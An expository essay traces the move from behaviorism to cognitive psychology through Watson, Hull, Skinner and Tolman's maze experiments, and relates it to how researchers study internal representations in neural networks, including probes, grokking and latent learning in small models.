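# From Behaviorism to Cognitive Psychology: What the Shift Implies for Theories of Neural Networks' Internal Representations

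## Stimulus-response theory, internal representations and neural networks

Behaviorism is a family of views on which psychology should study what organisms do and explain it by their environment and past training. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, some version of it was very popular among researchers who studied behavior from about the 1920s until cognitive science began to mature around 1960. Cognitive psychology, which took over much of behaviorism's subject matter, explains behavior by internal states that stand for things, such as a remembered word, the layout of a building, or the structure of a sentence.

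The shift interests AI researchers because they can study artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, in two similar ways: through their inputs and outputs, or through what their internal activity represents. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, argue that most research on these networks still makes the behaviorist's assumption, and that newer tools for examining their internals could bring a shift like the one in psychology. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, draws the same parallel for the tests the field uses to measure machine intelligence. Others draw the opposite lesson from this history. Judging between these views requires knowing what the behaviorists believed, which varied among them.

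### Watson, Hull and Skinner

*Commentary on "Psychology as the Behaviorist View It"* (Wozniak, 1997) recounts that the American psychologist John B. Watson set out the behaviorist program in a 1913 lecture at Columbia University, after nearly twelve years of animal experiments. Psychology at the time studied consciousness, mainly through introspection, in which trained observers reported on their own sensations, images and feelings. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) complained that introspection could not settle disputes among psychologists, such as how many attributes a visual sensation has, or whether there are four elementary color sensations or an enormous number. When one laboratory failed to reproduce another's result, psychologists blamed the observer's training, whereas a chemist would have suspected the apparatus.

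Watson wanted psychology to be a natural science that aimed to predict and control behavior and described it in terms of stimulus, response and habit. For example, suppose an animal has learned to go to one of two colored lights for food. Earlier psychologists asked whether the animal sees two colors or two shades of gray, while Watson asked whether it is responding to the difference in wavelength or intensity, which control experiments can answer.

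Watson proposed that thought consists of "motor habits in the larynx", faint speech movements that each trigger the next and that instruments could in principle record. He conceded that recording them might never be practical, and that the methods of 1913 could not yet be used to study imagination, judgment or reasoning. An account of this general kind is called a stimulus-response theory. It explains behavior by learned links between stimuli and responses, without reference to what the organism represents.

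Clark Hull, at Yale, tried to turn stimulus-response theory into a mathematical science. UTEP's *Kenneth Spence*, a University of Texas at El Paso page on one of Hull's students, gives the central idea as a multiplication, which in simplified symbols reads:

E = H × D

E is reaction potential, the strength of an animal's tendency to make a particular response to a particular stimulus. H is habit strength, how strongly past training has linked that response to that stimulus. D is drive, the motivation that comes from a need such as hunger or thirst.

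Hull's *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, a set of eighteen postulates dated 1949, ties each term to something an experimenter can count or time. Habit strength, H, grows with N, the number of reinforced trials, in which the response leads to a reward that reduces a need. It follows the equation H = 1 − 10^(−aN), where a is a constant that the experimenter fits to data. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens below 1. If a is 0.03, for illustration, H is about 0.50 after ten trials, 0.75 after twenty and 0.87 after thirty. Drive depends on hours without food. According to Hull, it rises almost linearly for about three hours, stays nearly level, climbs again to a peak at around 59 hours, and then falls as starvation weakens the animal.

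Since the terms multiply, reaction potential is zero if either one is zero. An untrained rat therefore has a reaction potential of zero however hungry it gets. If two rats have had twenty trials each, and D is 0.8 for the hungry one and 0.2 for the one that has just eaten, their reaction potentials are 0.60 and 0.15, although both have learned the same amount. Hull added that reaction potential varies from moment to moment, and that the animal responds only when it exceeds a threshold. His full 1949 equation has three more multipliers, for stimulus intensity, the amount of food and the delay before the food arrives, which the two-term version holds fixed.

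B. F. Skinner, the behaviorist best known to philosophers and the public, faulted H because nobody had ever observed it. In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, Skinner (1950) objected to any explanation of behavior that appeals to events "at some other level of observation", described in different terms from the behavior itself. The objection applied to synapses, expectations and Hull's reaction potential. It was largely practical. A psychologist who explains a rat's run down an alley by its expectation of food must then explain the expectation, which is at least as hard, and will probably forget to do so.

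Skinner replaced such terms with a measurement, the rate at which an animal repeats a response such as pecking a disc on the wall. A pigeon could peck four or five thousand times an hour for as long as fifteen hours. The rate could vary by a factor of about a thousand between conditions, and it changed smoothly enough in single birds that he didn't need to average over many. On this account, learning is a change in the probability of a response, and the aim of the science is to relate that probability to conditions the experimenter can manipulate. Skinner thought this approach would extend to the "higher" processes. Ten pigeons learned to peck whichever of two side keys matched the color of a middle key. Skinner described this as a sequence of trained responses (look at the sample, then strike red after red or green after green) with no inner act of comparing. He did accept one kind of theory,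 a compact formal summary of the data that referred to nothing beyond them.

Skinner accepted that people have private thoughts and feelings, but in 1953 he argued that inner states "are not relevant in a functional analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He reasoned that if water deprivation reliably makes an animal thirsty, and thirst reliably makes it drink, then some law connects deprivation directly with drinking, and psychologists can use that law without referring to thirst. He regarded thinking as behavior inside the skin, which the environment had to explain just as it explained other behavior.

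### Tolman, a behaviorist with internal variables

Edward Tolman, who worked at Berkeley, complicates any simple account of the shift from behaviorism to cognitive psychology. Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, credits him with being the first to see that understanding animal behavior requires experiments on purpose and knowledge. Watson would not have put it in those terms. Yet Tolman's evidence was behavior, especially the choices rats made between left and right in a maze.

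To explain the choices, Tolman placed what he called intervening variables between the stimulus and the response. In the strict sense, an intervening variable is a theoretical term that only summarizes relations among observable quantities. Drive, for example, can be a single number, D, that summarizes how hours without food affect how fast a rat runs, how often it presses a lever and how soon it gives up when the food stops coming. Hull used such variables too, but according to UTEP's *Edward Tolman*, Tolman felt no need to put his in stimulus-response terms. He could write about expectations, and eventually about a rat's "cognitive map" of a maze.

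Scholars disagree about how literally Tolman meant this. The usual reading is that he broke with behaviorism in 1948 by crediting rats with mental maps. Delmore (2024) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that Tolman treated such terms as instruments for prediction, remained a behaviorist, and hardly mentioned the maps in his later work. Delmore makes a good case that Tolman remained a behaviorist. It is less clear what Tolman took the maps to be, since his 1948 article is full of metaphor but he also places "something like a field map" in the rat's brain.

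### Three theses under one name

People who argue about behaviorism often have different claims in mind. At least three need separating:

- **The evidence thesis:** only behavior counts as evidence in psychology.
- **The observables thesis:** the laws of psychology should link only observable quantities, such as hours without food and rate of pecking.
- **The association thesis:** all learning is the strengthening or weakening of associations.

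These claims are logically independent. A scientist can accept that only behavior is evidence and still infer hidden states from it, much as chemists inferred atoms from the proportions in which substances combine. One can also hold that all learning is association while treating the strength of an association as a hidden quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies behaviorism differently, and includes a claim more common among philosophers, that to ascribe a belief to someone is just to describe how that person tends to behave.

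| | Only behavior is evidence | Laws link only observables | All learning is association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | Yes | Yes, if tiny speech movements count as observable | Yes, in the form of habits |
| Hull | Yes | No | Yes |
| Skinner | Yes, with private events counted as behavior | Yes | Not in those words |
| Tolman | Yes | No | No |

Skinner's last entry is debatable. Historians place him in the associationist tradition because he explained behavior entirely by a history of reinforcement. But he listed "strength of bond" among the theoretical entities that psychology could do without, so he could hardly have defined learning as a change in it. Hull's "no" in the middle column also needs a qualification. He allowed hidden quantities in his laws, but only where equations tied them to things an experimenter could measure.

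The differences matter when someone claims to have refuted behaviorism. If rats learned a maze without any reward, that would be evidence against Hull's law of habit growth, in which habit strength depends on the number of reinforced trials. It would not be evidence against the evidence thesis, because the finding would itself consist of behavior.

### What counts as an internal representation

Cognitive psychologists and people who study neural networks both talk of internal representations, often without saying what would qualify. A workable definition has three conditions. An internal representation is a state inside a system such that:

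1. it carries information about something;
2. the system uses it because it carries that information;
3. it can be wrong.

A state carries information about a thing, in this sense, if it varies with the thing closely enough that someone who knew the state could guess the thing better than by chance. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses that information, so they fail the condition about use. Three harder cases show where the definition makes a difference.

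In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and switches off the heating. The bend varies with room temperature, and the designer connected it to the switch for that reason. The bend can also be wrong, since a candle held under the strip switches off the heating even in a freezing room. The thermostat therefore has an internal representation, though a very poor one. This conclusion depends on taking the bend to represent the temperature of the room. If it represented only the temperature of the strip, the candle would cause no error. The bend represents the room's temperature because the device is used to heat rooms.

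A paper map carries information about streets and can be wrong, but it is not an internal representation because it is not a state inside the hiker who uses it. If the hiker memorizes the map, some state of the hiker's brain may meet all three conditions.

The lookup table is the most instructive case. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a table that pairs every possible input with a suitable output. As Konigsberg recounts the argument, a machine that merely consulted the table could behave just like an intelligent agent without any reasoning. Such a machine does have representations, but they represent only the identity of the input. When the machine finds the matching row, its state carries information about which input arrived, and the machine uses that state to produce the output. If the matching mechanism makes an error, the state is wrong. Thousands of rows may hold questions about rain,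 but the machine has no state common to them that stands for rain.

Stimulus-response theory supplies a fourth case. In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), Hull imagined an animal that repeatedly meets the same series of events, ending in something harmful. Each event evokes a response, and each response produces sensations, from the muscles for instance. With repetition, the sensations from one response become linked to the next response. After that, the first event is enough to set off the whole series inside the animal. This internal series can run faster than the events outside, so the animal flees before the harm arrives. Hull called the internal series "a kind of replica" of a segment of the world.

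Hull's chain has a fair claim to be an internal representation under the three conditions. It carries information about what is coming, the animal's escape depends on it, and it is wrong when the first event happens and nothing follows. But every link in it is an ordinary association between a stimulus and a response. Stimulus-response theorists could therefore accept inner events, even ones that mirror the world, and keep their theory. Hull could have dropped the word "replica" and made the same predictions. A cognitive psychologist who explains a detour by the animal's map of the maze cannot drop the word "map", because the prediction comes from what the map shows.

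### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It is usually written f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as the pixels of an image or a stretch of text, and θ is the full set of parameters. The value of f is the output, such as a label for the image or a probability for each word that could come next.

The computer works out f in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a simple fixed operation, and passes the result on. The numbers computed between input and output are called hidden activations. They are hidden only in the sense that they are neither input nor output; anyone with a copy of the network can print them out.

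The parameters begin as more or less random numbers, and training adjusts them. For each example in the training data, a quantity called the loss, L, measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. The standard rule, gradient descent, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each measuring how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this step a very large number of times. Engineers choose the update rule and the data, but they usually don't choose what the hidden activations come to represent.

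Hull had no such access to a rat. He was trying to guess the learning rule, and the "connections" in his theory were quantities he inferred from running speeds and error counts. But Davies and Khakzar point out that even though researchers know a network's computations and learned parameters, they still cannot simply read off what knowledge the parameters encode. One way to find out is to use a probe, a small model that learns to read a given property from the activations. If a language model is given the words "The cat meows for dinner", a probe may be able to tell from the activations alone that "cat" is a noun and "meows" a verb. However, a sufficiently flexible probe can learn the task by itself, in which case its success reflects the probe more than the network.

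### Two theories of one small network

A network small enough to check by hand makes the contrast between the two kinds of theory plain. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, for the brightness of a left and a right lamp, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Its task is to output 1 when exactly one lamp is on, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that training has produced two hidden activations and an output as follows, where "max" means the larger of the two numbers:

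h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

With both lamps off, h₁, h₂ and the output are all 0. With one lamp on, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1. With both on, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 2 − 2 = 0, as required.

An input-output theory describes the network only in terms of its training data, inputs and outputs. For this network, the theory might be that after training on the four combinations, the network outputs 1 for one lamp and 0 for none or two. To cover new inputs, the theorist could add the rule that the network outputs the average of the correct outputs for the training cases with the most similar inputs. A representation-level theory explains or predicts the network's behavior by what its internal activations represent. For this network, the theory would be that h₁ represents the total light, h₂ represents the light in excess of one full lamp, and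 the output is the total minus twice the excess.

Setting both lamps to half brightness, which never happened in training, gives an input equally far from all four training cases. Two of those cases have the answer 1 and two have the answer 0, so the similarity rule predicts 0.5. The total light is 1 and there is no excess, so the representation-level theory predicts 1, which is what the network outputs.

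We shouldn't make too much of this, because the similarity rule was only one guess, and an input-output theorist who runs the half-brightness test can record the answer and adopt a better rule. But a representation-level theorist can predict the answer before the test by looking inside the network and correctly describing what its hidden activations represent. The training data alone don't determine the answer. For example, another network, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂, also gives the right output in all four training cases. Its hidden activations represent which lamp is brighter and by how much, and at half brightness it outputs 0.

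We also need the right description of what h₁ represents. Saying that h₁ in the original network represents the number of lamps that are on would fit all four training cases. But when two lamps are at half brightness, h₁ is 1, which is a miscount if h₁ represents the number of lamps on and correct if it represents total light. The thermostat's strip raised the same difficulty.

Davies and Khakzar classify methods for studying large networks as behaviorist if the methods explain a single output by the input features that mattered to it, or by a change to the input that would have altered it. They contrast these methods with research on what networks represent and what operations they perform on those representations, and regard the two approaches as complementary.

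### From 1913 to about 1970

The dates below come mostly from Konigsberg and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many writers call the later part of the period the "cognitive revolution", though some historians dispute the label.

- **1913:** Watson lectures at Columbia and publishes the behaviorist program.
- **1930:** Hull describes knowledge and foresight as chains of habits.
- **1938:** Tolman gives the most systematic account of his intervening variables.
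- **1943:** Hull publishes *Principles of Behavior*.
- **1948:** Tolman publishes "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men".
- **1950:** Skinner asks whether psychology needs theories of learning. In the same year the mathematician Alan Turing proposes to judge whether machines think by how they converse.
- **1953:** Skinner publishes *Science and Human Behavior*.
- **1956:** On September 11 the psychologist George Miller, the linguist Noam Chomsky, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of artificial intelligence, present papers at one symposium at MIT. Miller later took that day as the symbolic start of the cognitive revolution.
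- **1957:** Skinner publishes *Verbal Behavior*, a behaviorist account of language.
- **1958:** Behaviorists start the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*.
- **1959:** Chomsky publishes a hostile review of *Verbal Behavior*.
- **1960:** Cognitive science begins to mature, a process that the encyclopedia dates from roughly this year to 1985.
- **1968:** Behaviorists start another journal, the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*.

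## Learning that does not show in behavior, and maps of mazes

The best-known evidence against Hull's law of habit growth comes from two Berkeley experiments that predate the law. In both, rats ran through mazes without finding food. Hugh Blodgett published the first in 1929, and Tolman and Charles Honzik published the second in 1930.

### Food on the eleventh day

Blodgett ran rats through a maze with six choice points, one run a day, and counted how often they entered a blind alley. One group found food at the end of every run. A second group found no food in the maze until the seventh day, and for the first six days ate in the home cage about two hours after each run. A third group first found food on day three. Each group's error count barely fell while it found no food, then dropped sharply right after its first meal in the maze. Blodgett called what the rats had learned before that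 meal "latent learning", which means learning that does not show in behavior until conditions change.

Tolman and Honzik used larger groups and a maze of fourteen T-shaped units. One group always found food at the end of the maze, one never did, and one first found it on day 11, so the food could not affect that group's performance until the day 12 run. Ormrod (2007), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, reports that errors fell only somewhat over the first ten days in the two groups that had found no food. By day 12 the third group was doing as well as the group that always found food, and it later did slightly better.

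With the illustrative constant of 0.03 used earlier, Hull's equation gives a habit strength of 0.07 after one rewarded run and 0.53 after eleven. Before the day 12 run, the third group had been rewarded once and the always-fed group eleven times, yet the two groups made about equally few errors that day.

The argument that many people have drawn from this result runs as follows:

1. Rats that found no food in the maze made many more errors than rats that found food every day.
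2. After a single meal in the maze, they made about as few.
3. One rewarded run is too little to teach a rat the maze, since the always-fed rats needed many.
4. So the rats had learned the maze before the meal, when their behavior hardly showed it.
5. Learning of this kind consists in building an internal map, and not in strengthening responses.
6. So stimulus-response theory is false.

### Incentive and unnoticed rewards

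The argument is persuasive as far as step 4. A stimulus-response theorist can accept that the rats had learned something before day 11 but deny that they had learned it without reward, since a run without food can still end in a reward. At the end of each run the experimenter lifted the rat out of the maze, and it went back to its home cage and later ate. Correct turns led to this removal sooner and blind alleys delayed it, so correct turns could have gained a little more habit strength than wrong ones. The small improvement in the unfed groups is what we would expect if leaving the maze were a weak reward.

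That leaves the sudden drop in errors. Here Hull could use the 1949 equation's multiplier for the amount of food, usually called incentive and written K. (In his 1943 book the amount of food had instead helped to set how strong a habit could become.) With the other two extra multipliers held fixed, the equation is:

E = H × D × K

Suppose that after ten unfed runs, the habit of turning the right way at some choice point has a strength of 0.5, and the habit of turning into the blind alley has a strength of 0.3. Drive is 1 throughout, and K is 0.2 when the maze holds no food. The two reaction potentials are then 0.10 and 0.06, a gap of 0.04. If moment-to-moment variation gives the gap a standard deviation of 0.1, the rat turns the wrong way about 34% of the time, or nearly five times in fourteen choices. When the rat then finds food, K rises to 1. The habits are unchanged, but the gap is now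 0.20, so the rat errs about 2% of the time and most runs contain no errors.

These numbers are invented, but they show that a theory with only habits, drives and incentives can produce the curve that Tolman and Honzik found. However, this reply requires K to jump after a single meal while H grows slowly over many trials, and Hull had no independent reason to expect this before the experiments. Incentive also doesn't easily explain an experiment by Elliott that Ormrod describes. Rats that had been running for bran mash, a favorite food, began to find sunflower seeds instead. They slowed down, as expected if K fell, but they became slower than rats that had found sunflower seeds all along. If K depends only on the present food, the two groups should have ended up equally fast. Tolman would have attributed the difference to a disappointed expectation.

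A better experiment would reward both turns equally during training, so that neither habit would become stronger than the other. Kenneth Spence, Hull's student, and Ronald Lippitt did this at Iowa with a Y-shaped maze that had food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rats had eaten and drunk their fill before each run, and their only reward was a return to a cage with other rats, whichever way they went. They ran to each side twice a day for seven days. Then the experimenters made some of them hungry and the others thirsty. On the first test run, more of the hungry rats went left than right, and the thirsty rats did the reverse.

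Tolman considered this probably the best demonstration of latent learning, and it is harder for Hull to explain than the others. A follower of Hull could still appeal to the chains of inner responses that the 1930 paper described. On this view, the left arm comes to evoke faint traces of the response to food, and hunger makes the sensations from those traces better able to guide the rat's turn. But a rat too full to eat has little chance to acquire such traces, so the explanation seems strained.

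Other experiments went against Tolman. When Spence and Lippitt trained thirsty rats in a similar maze and then tested them hungry, the rats kept going to the side where they had found water. Tolman could explain this, since he held in 1948 that strong motivation narrows an animal's map. This is reasonable, but it let him explain both success and failure, and he gave no way to calculate how thirsty a rat must be before it stops noticing food.

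*Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and found that they largely omitted the replies. Textbooks asserted that the experiments proved beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, that behavioral theories could not explain the results, and that Tolman's map was the only explanation. Many also described Skinner as a stimulus-response theorist who thought learning required reinforcement. Textbook captions still move readily from step 4 to step 5. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* says Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the "spatial layout" without reward, and Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, citing Tolman, says the rats had a cognitive map. But a rat could have made the same scores by learning fourteen separate turns, without knowing where the food lay relative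 to the start.

A more modest conclusion does follow, namely that a rat's current performance is not enough to predict how food will change it. Suppose one rat has made ten runs without food, and another is new to the maze but happens to make as many errors. Finding food once will affect them differently, and a psychologist who wants to predict the difference must know either the rats' histories or something about their current internal states. Skinner could use the histories, while Hull used a hidden quantity, habit strength, that can grow before behavior changes. Both sides could therefore separate what an animal has learned from how well it currently performs, but they still disagreed about what it had learned.

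### The sunburst maze

Tolman needed an experiment in which a rat would go one way if it knew the turns and another way if it knew where the food was. He published one with Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish in 1946. In training, a rat crossed a round table, entered a short walled alley straight ahead, and then turned left, right and right again onto a long path to the food. Training lasted four days, and *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) reports that only five runs covered the whole route.

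For the test, the experimenters blocked the alley and attached eighteen new paths that radiated from the table ten degrees apart. Path 6 pointed almost exactly at where the food had been, and paths 9 and 10 lay on either side of the blocked alley. A rat that had learned to run toward the alley should choose 9 or 10, the paths most like it, while a rat that had learned where the food was should choose path 6.

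Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 36% took path 6, the shortcut, and fewer than 10% took path 9 or 10. If the rats had chosen at random among the eighteen paths, about 6% would have taken each. Path 1, which led straight toward the side of the room where the food had been, was the second most popular, at 17%. The preference for the shortcut is striking, though nearly two thirds of the rats did not take it.

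A five-watt lamp near the food complicates the result, because it was the only light in the room and stood in the same place during the test. A rat that had learned to approach the light, or that went toward the most noticeable thing in the room, would have headed in roughly the right direction without knowing the layout. Ormrod's account of the experiment leaves out the lamp, and Delmore found the same omission in several works that treat the result as evidence for inner maps.

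Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish had considered this explanation and argued against it. A rat on the last stretch of the training route saw the lamp straight ahead, whereas a rat on path 6 saw it about fifty degrees to one side. To take path 6 because of the lamp, they argued, the rat would have to treat these two views as similar, and then paths 5 and 7 should have been popular too. But only 4% of the rats chose path 5 and 6% chose path 7. Kim answers that rats crossing the round table during training had also seen the lamp from the side. The low figures for paths 5 and 7 are a problem for the map explanation as well. Both paths looked just like path 6 and pointed only ten degrees away from it, so rats with a good map and an ordinary sense of direction should have chosen them more often. The isolated peak at path 6 may therefore be partly due to chance.

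Attempts to repeat the experiment suggest as much. In 1947 Gentry, Brown and Kaplan used the same maze and procedure, except that all eighteen paths were equally long, and no rat took path 6. Moving the lamp or using a stronger bulb did not restore the preference for the shortcut. Tolman's group had suggested that further training would lead more rats to take the shortcut, so Gentry's group gave nine extra runs, but this did not work either. (Tolman's 1948 article lists too many repetitions of the original path among the causes of narrow maps, so further training should make the shortcut less likely.) Birch and Korn also failed to reproduce the result in 1958, using the original short paths. Only seven of their twelve rats followed any path to the end, and none of them chose 5, 6 or 7.

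The 1947 study could not measure how well its rats had learned the route. In 1948 Gentry, Brown and Lee therefore trained 80 rats on a maze with eight choice points until the rats averaged about a third of an error per run. The experimenters then blocked the route and offered ten new paths. More than half of the rats took one of the two paths nearest the blocked one, although these led away from the food, and only 5% took the shortcut.

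In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) rebuilt the maze in virtual reality and tested sixty people in three groups of twenty. With a light above the goal, path 6 was the most common choice, with four people taking it. With even lighting and no beacon, one person took path 6 and seven took path 9 or 10. The table compares the versions for which Kim gives both figures.

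| Experiment | Path toward the goal (6) | Paths beside the blocked alley (9 or 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish, lamp near food | 36% | 9.5% |
| Gentry, Brown and Kaplan, lamp near food | 0% | 37.5% |
| Gentry, Brown and Kaplan, nine extra runs | 0% | 30% |
| Wilson and Wilson, people, no beacon | 5% | 35% |

The lamp cannot be the whole explanation, since Gentry's rats also had one and did not take the shortcut. In Wilson and Wilson's study, most people did not follow the light when the experimenters moved it to the other side for the test. Tolman's rats also had 18 days of earlier maze training, which may have made them better at the task than the rats in the later studies. Still, the original result is weak support for a theory.

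A different design avoids the lamp. Dudchenko and Grieves (2013), in *Cognitive maps and spatial inference in animals*, gave eight rats 110 training trials in a row of four square boxes connected by alleys, then blocked the usual route and opened a shortcut. The rats did not prefer it to the other ways out. Further training, on platforms visible from one another, did not help. In a last experiment with eleven new rats, some took the shortcut, but only those that had explored it earlier without reward. The groups were small, but the result fits poorly with the view that latent learning and map-reading are one ability. The rats could use a path they had explored without reward, which is latent learning, but could not infer a path they had never taken.

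### What a shortcut would show

Tolman used the term "cognitive map" for something that represents "routes and paths and environmental relationships" and determines the animal's choice. He compared the brain to a map control room and thought his opponents treated it as a telephone exchange, with each incoming call connected to an outgoing one. He also distinguished strip maps, which hold one path from the animal's position to the goal, from comprehensive maps, which cover a wider area. With a comprehensive map, the animal can still find its way when it starts somewhere else or finds a path blocked.

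Tolman wrote that the two kinds of map lead to the same behavior on a familiar route and to different behavior only when something in the environment changes. Whatever he thought was in the rat's brain, this made the map a hypothesis about behavior that an experimenter could test. One of Ritchie's experiments gave a partial result. He trained fifty rats to find food at one of two places and then started them from the opposite side of the room. Of the 42 that made a choice, most ran toward the correct side of the room but not toward the exact spot. Tolman described their maps as not completely adequate, though this experiment also had lights.

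If an animal takes a shortcut it has never traveled, with no beacon to guide it, it must have learned more than a chain of turns, but it need not have a comprehensive map. Many animals use path integration, keeping a running total of their own movements to track the direction and distance back to the start. Suppose an animal learns that food lies 3 meters east of its nest and water 4 meters north. At the food, it can work out that the water is 3 meters west and 4 meters north, a straight run of 5 meters. It needs only two stored vectors, each a distance and direction from the nest, and a way to combine them. Bouchekioua, Blaisdell and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial inference without a cognitive map*, propose a model of this sort, in which animals link such vectors by association, and argue that it can account for both detours and shortcuts.

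Bouchekioua and colleagues present their model as an alternative to cognitive maps, and it is one, but it still uses internal representations. A stored arrow to the water meets all three conditions in the definition given earlier, because it carries information about where the water is, the animal uses it for that reason, and it is wrong if someone has moved the water. Some of the long dispute over maps comes from confusing whether animals have cognitive maps with whether they have internal representations. Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps?*, found that some researchers used "cognitive map" for a memory of landmarks that allows new shortcuts, and others for any representation of space. He concluded that nobody had conclusively shown a map of the first kind in any animal, because simpler explanations of the shortcuts were always available.

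The evidence has improved since then. Miller (2021), in *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps*, describes a study that tracked fruit bats from their first flight, so the researchers knew which routes each bat had flown before. The bats took new shortcuts both inside and outside their home ranges. Kim cautions that they may have been using a landmark the researchers did not recognize, like the lamp in the sunburst maze. Even so, the failures with rats in small mazes don't show that animals in general lack maps, and recordings of cells in the rat brain that respond to location have kept researchers considering the hypothesis for rats.

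People can fail to take a shortcut through a maze and still know enough to sketch its layout. Wilson and Wilson asked their participants to draw the training maze afterward. Most of the drawings were fairly accurate, including those from the group without a beacon, in which only one person took the direct path. Drawing quality barely correlated with path choice. Wilson and Wilson infer that people worked out the drawings when asked and had chosen their paths by other means. Whether or not that is right, the participants had the information needed to sketch the maze, and most did not use it to find the goal. Experiments on rats could not include a drawing test to check for such unused information.

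### Networks that learn before their scores improve

Researchers can look for latent learning in a neural network by comparing its activations with its scores during training. The best-studied case is called grokking. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, and withheld some of the problems for testing. In one run the network answered nearly all its training problems correctly within about a thousand steps but did badly on the withheld problems for hundreds of thousands of steps more. Then its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

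Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the network had been making progress during the flat period. Their network learned to add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They took the trained network apart and found that it represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. In simplified form, the score it gives to each possible answer c is a sum of five terms of the form

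cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

with a different whole number k in each term. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, and at any wrong answer the terms add up to less.

Knowing this, Nanda's group went back to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network would do if its outputs contained only those five frequencies. This measure began to improve long before test accuracy did. The network had first memorized the answers to the training problems and then gradually developed the rotation method alongside them. Test accuracy jumped late, when weight decay, a part of the training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, removed most of what remained of the memorized answers.

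The first four steps of the argument from latent learning therefore have close counterparts in networks. A network with poor test scores may still have learned something general. The fifth step is also better supported than it was for rats, because Nanda's group could examine what the network had learned and found a method that works for pairs of numbers the network had never seen. But nothing in the network's training corresponds to the food introduced on day 11. Training continued unchanged, and the general method emerged as the memorized answers faded.

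Nanda's group calculated their measure from the network's outputs, which include a score for every possible answer, not just its final answer. An input-output theorist can therefore correctly reply that the progress was visible in the outputs and that test accuracy was too coarse a measure to show it. However, the researchers knew which five frequencies to look for because they had already worked out how the finished network does addition. A theorist who had only the outputs could in principle have found the same pattern, but would have had little to guide the search.

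Later work made the internal account more useful for prediction. Also in 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues argued that the general method wins because it produces equally confident answers with smaller parameters, and that this advantage disappears when there are so few training problems that memorizing them doesn't take larger parameters. If so, a network that has learned the general method should go back to memorizing, and do badly on the test again, when it continues training on a much smaller set of problems. Varma and colleagues observed this when they ran the experiment.

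A network's internal progress does not always come before improvement in its scores. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, followed a network that was learning to give directions through Manhattan. As its performance on navigation tests improved, they could read its position from its activations more easily, and the two measures rose closely together. Researchers therefore have to check for latent progress case by case.

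### Information that a network stores and cannot use

In grokking, a network learns something that its scores don't show. The rats in Spence and Lippitt's maze also learned without showing it, but they learned something they had no use for at the time. They learned where the food was while they were full, and later used that knowledge for a new purpose. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, use Tolman's notion in this second sense. They argue that networks are mostly bad at this kind of learning when they must rely on what training has stored in their parameters.

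For example, a model trained on the statement "Plato taught Aristotle" and on the question "Whom did Plato teach?" can later answer that question from memory. It can also answer the reverse question, "Who taught Aristotle?", if the statement is in its prompt, but generally not from memory. The model has learned the fact and can reverse facts, but it did not practice using this fact in that direction during training.

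Lampinen and colleagues tested this in several settings, using small networks trained from scratch. In one, the network learned many codes, each of which replaces 40 symbols with others. For some codes, certain symbols appeared in the code's definition but never in a message that used it. After training, the network could reproduce the definitions, and it could encode messages with the withheld symbols when its input included the definition. Without the definition, it scored close to zero on such messages. The result was the same for 200 reversed facts withheld from training on about 1,000 invented entities.

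Lampinen and colleagues also built a version of the rats' task. A simulated agent moved through mazes that each held 20 objects, and it could see only a five-by-five area of squares at a time. In each maze it practiced going to 15 of the objects and passed the other five many times without ever having them as a goal. When they then sent it to one of those five, it did far worse than on the practiced objects. Some of its successes probably came from wandering until it found the object.

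The agent's training included reproducing its observations, so it had to encode, to some degree, the unpracticed objects it passed. The codes are clearer evidence, because the network could recite the same pairs it failed to apply. In terms of the earlier definition, the network's parameters hold the information, but the network doesn't use it when the new task requires it. This is closer to what Hull would have expected than to what Tolman claimed for rats, because the network learned what its training tasks exercised. When Lampinen and colleagues tested a set of facts with strong associations between similar entities, the ordinary network did fairly well even on reversals, and it did worse when they weakened those associations.

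Lampinen and colleagues reduced this failure by giving the network a form of episodic memory. They fetched relevant examples from its past training and added them to its input, along with some irrelevant ones. The network then did very well on the codes and the reversals, and better, though far from perfectly, in the mazes. The researchers chose the relevant examples themselves, whereas a working system would have to find them on its own. The network also needed practice in using information in its input. Without that practice, it reached only about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codes, even with the fetched examples. In some experiments, damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for episodic memory, impairs latent learning in rats, so the remedy may resemble what rats do. Language models that look up documents before answering already use a similar method.

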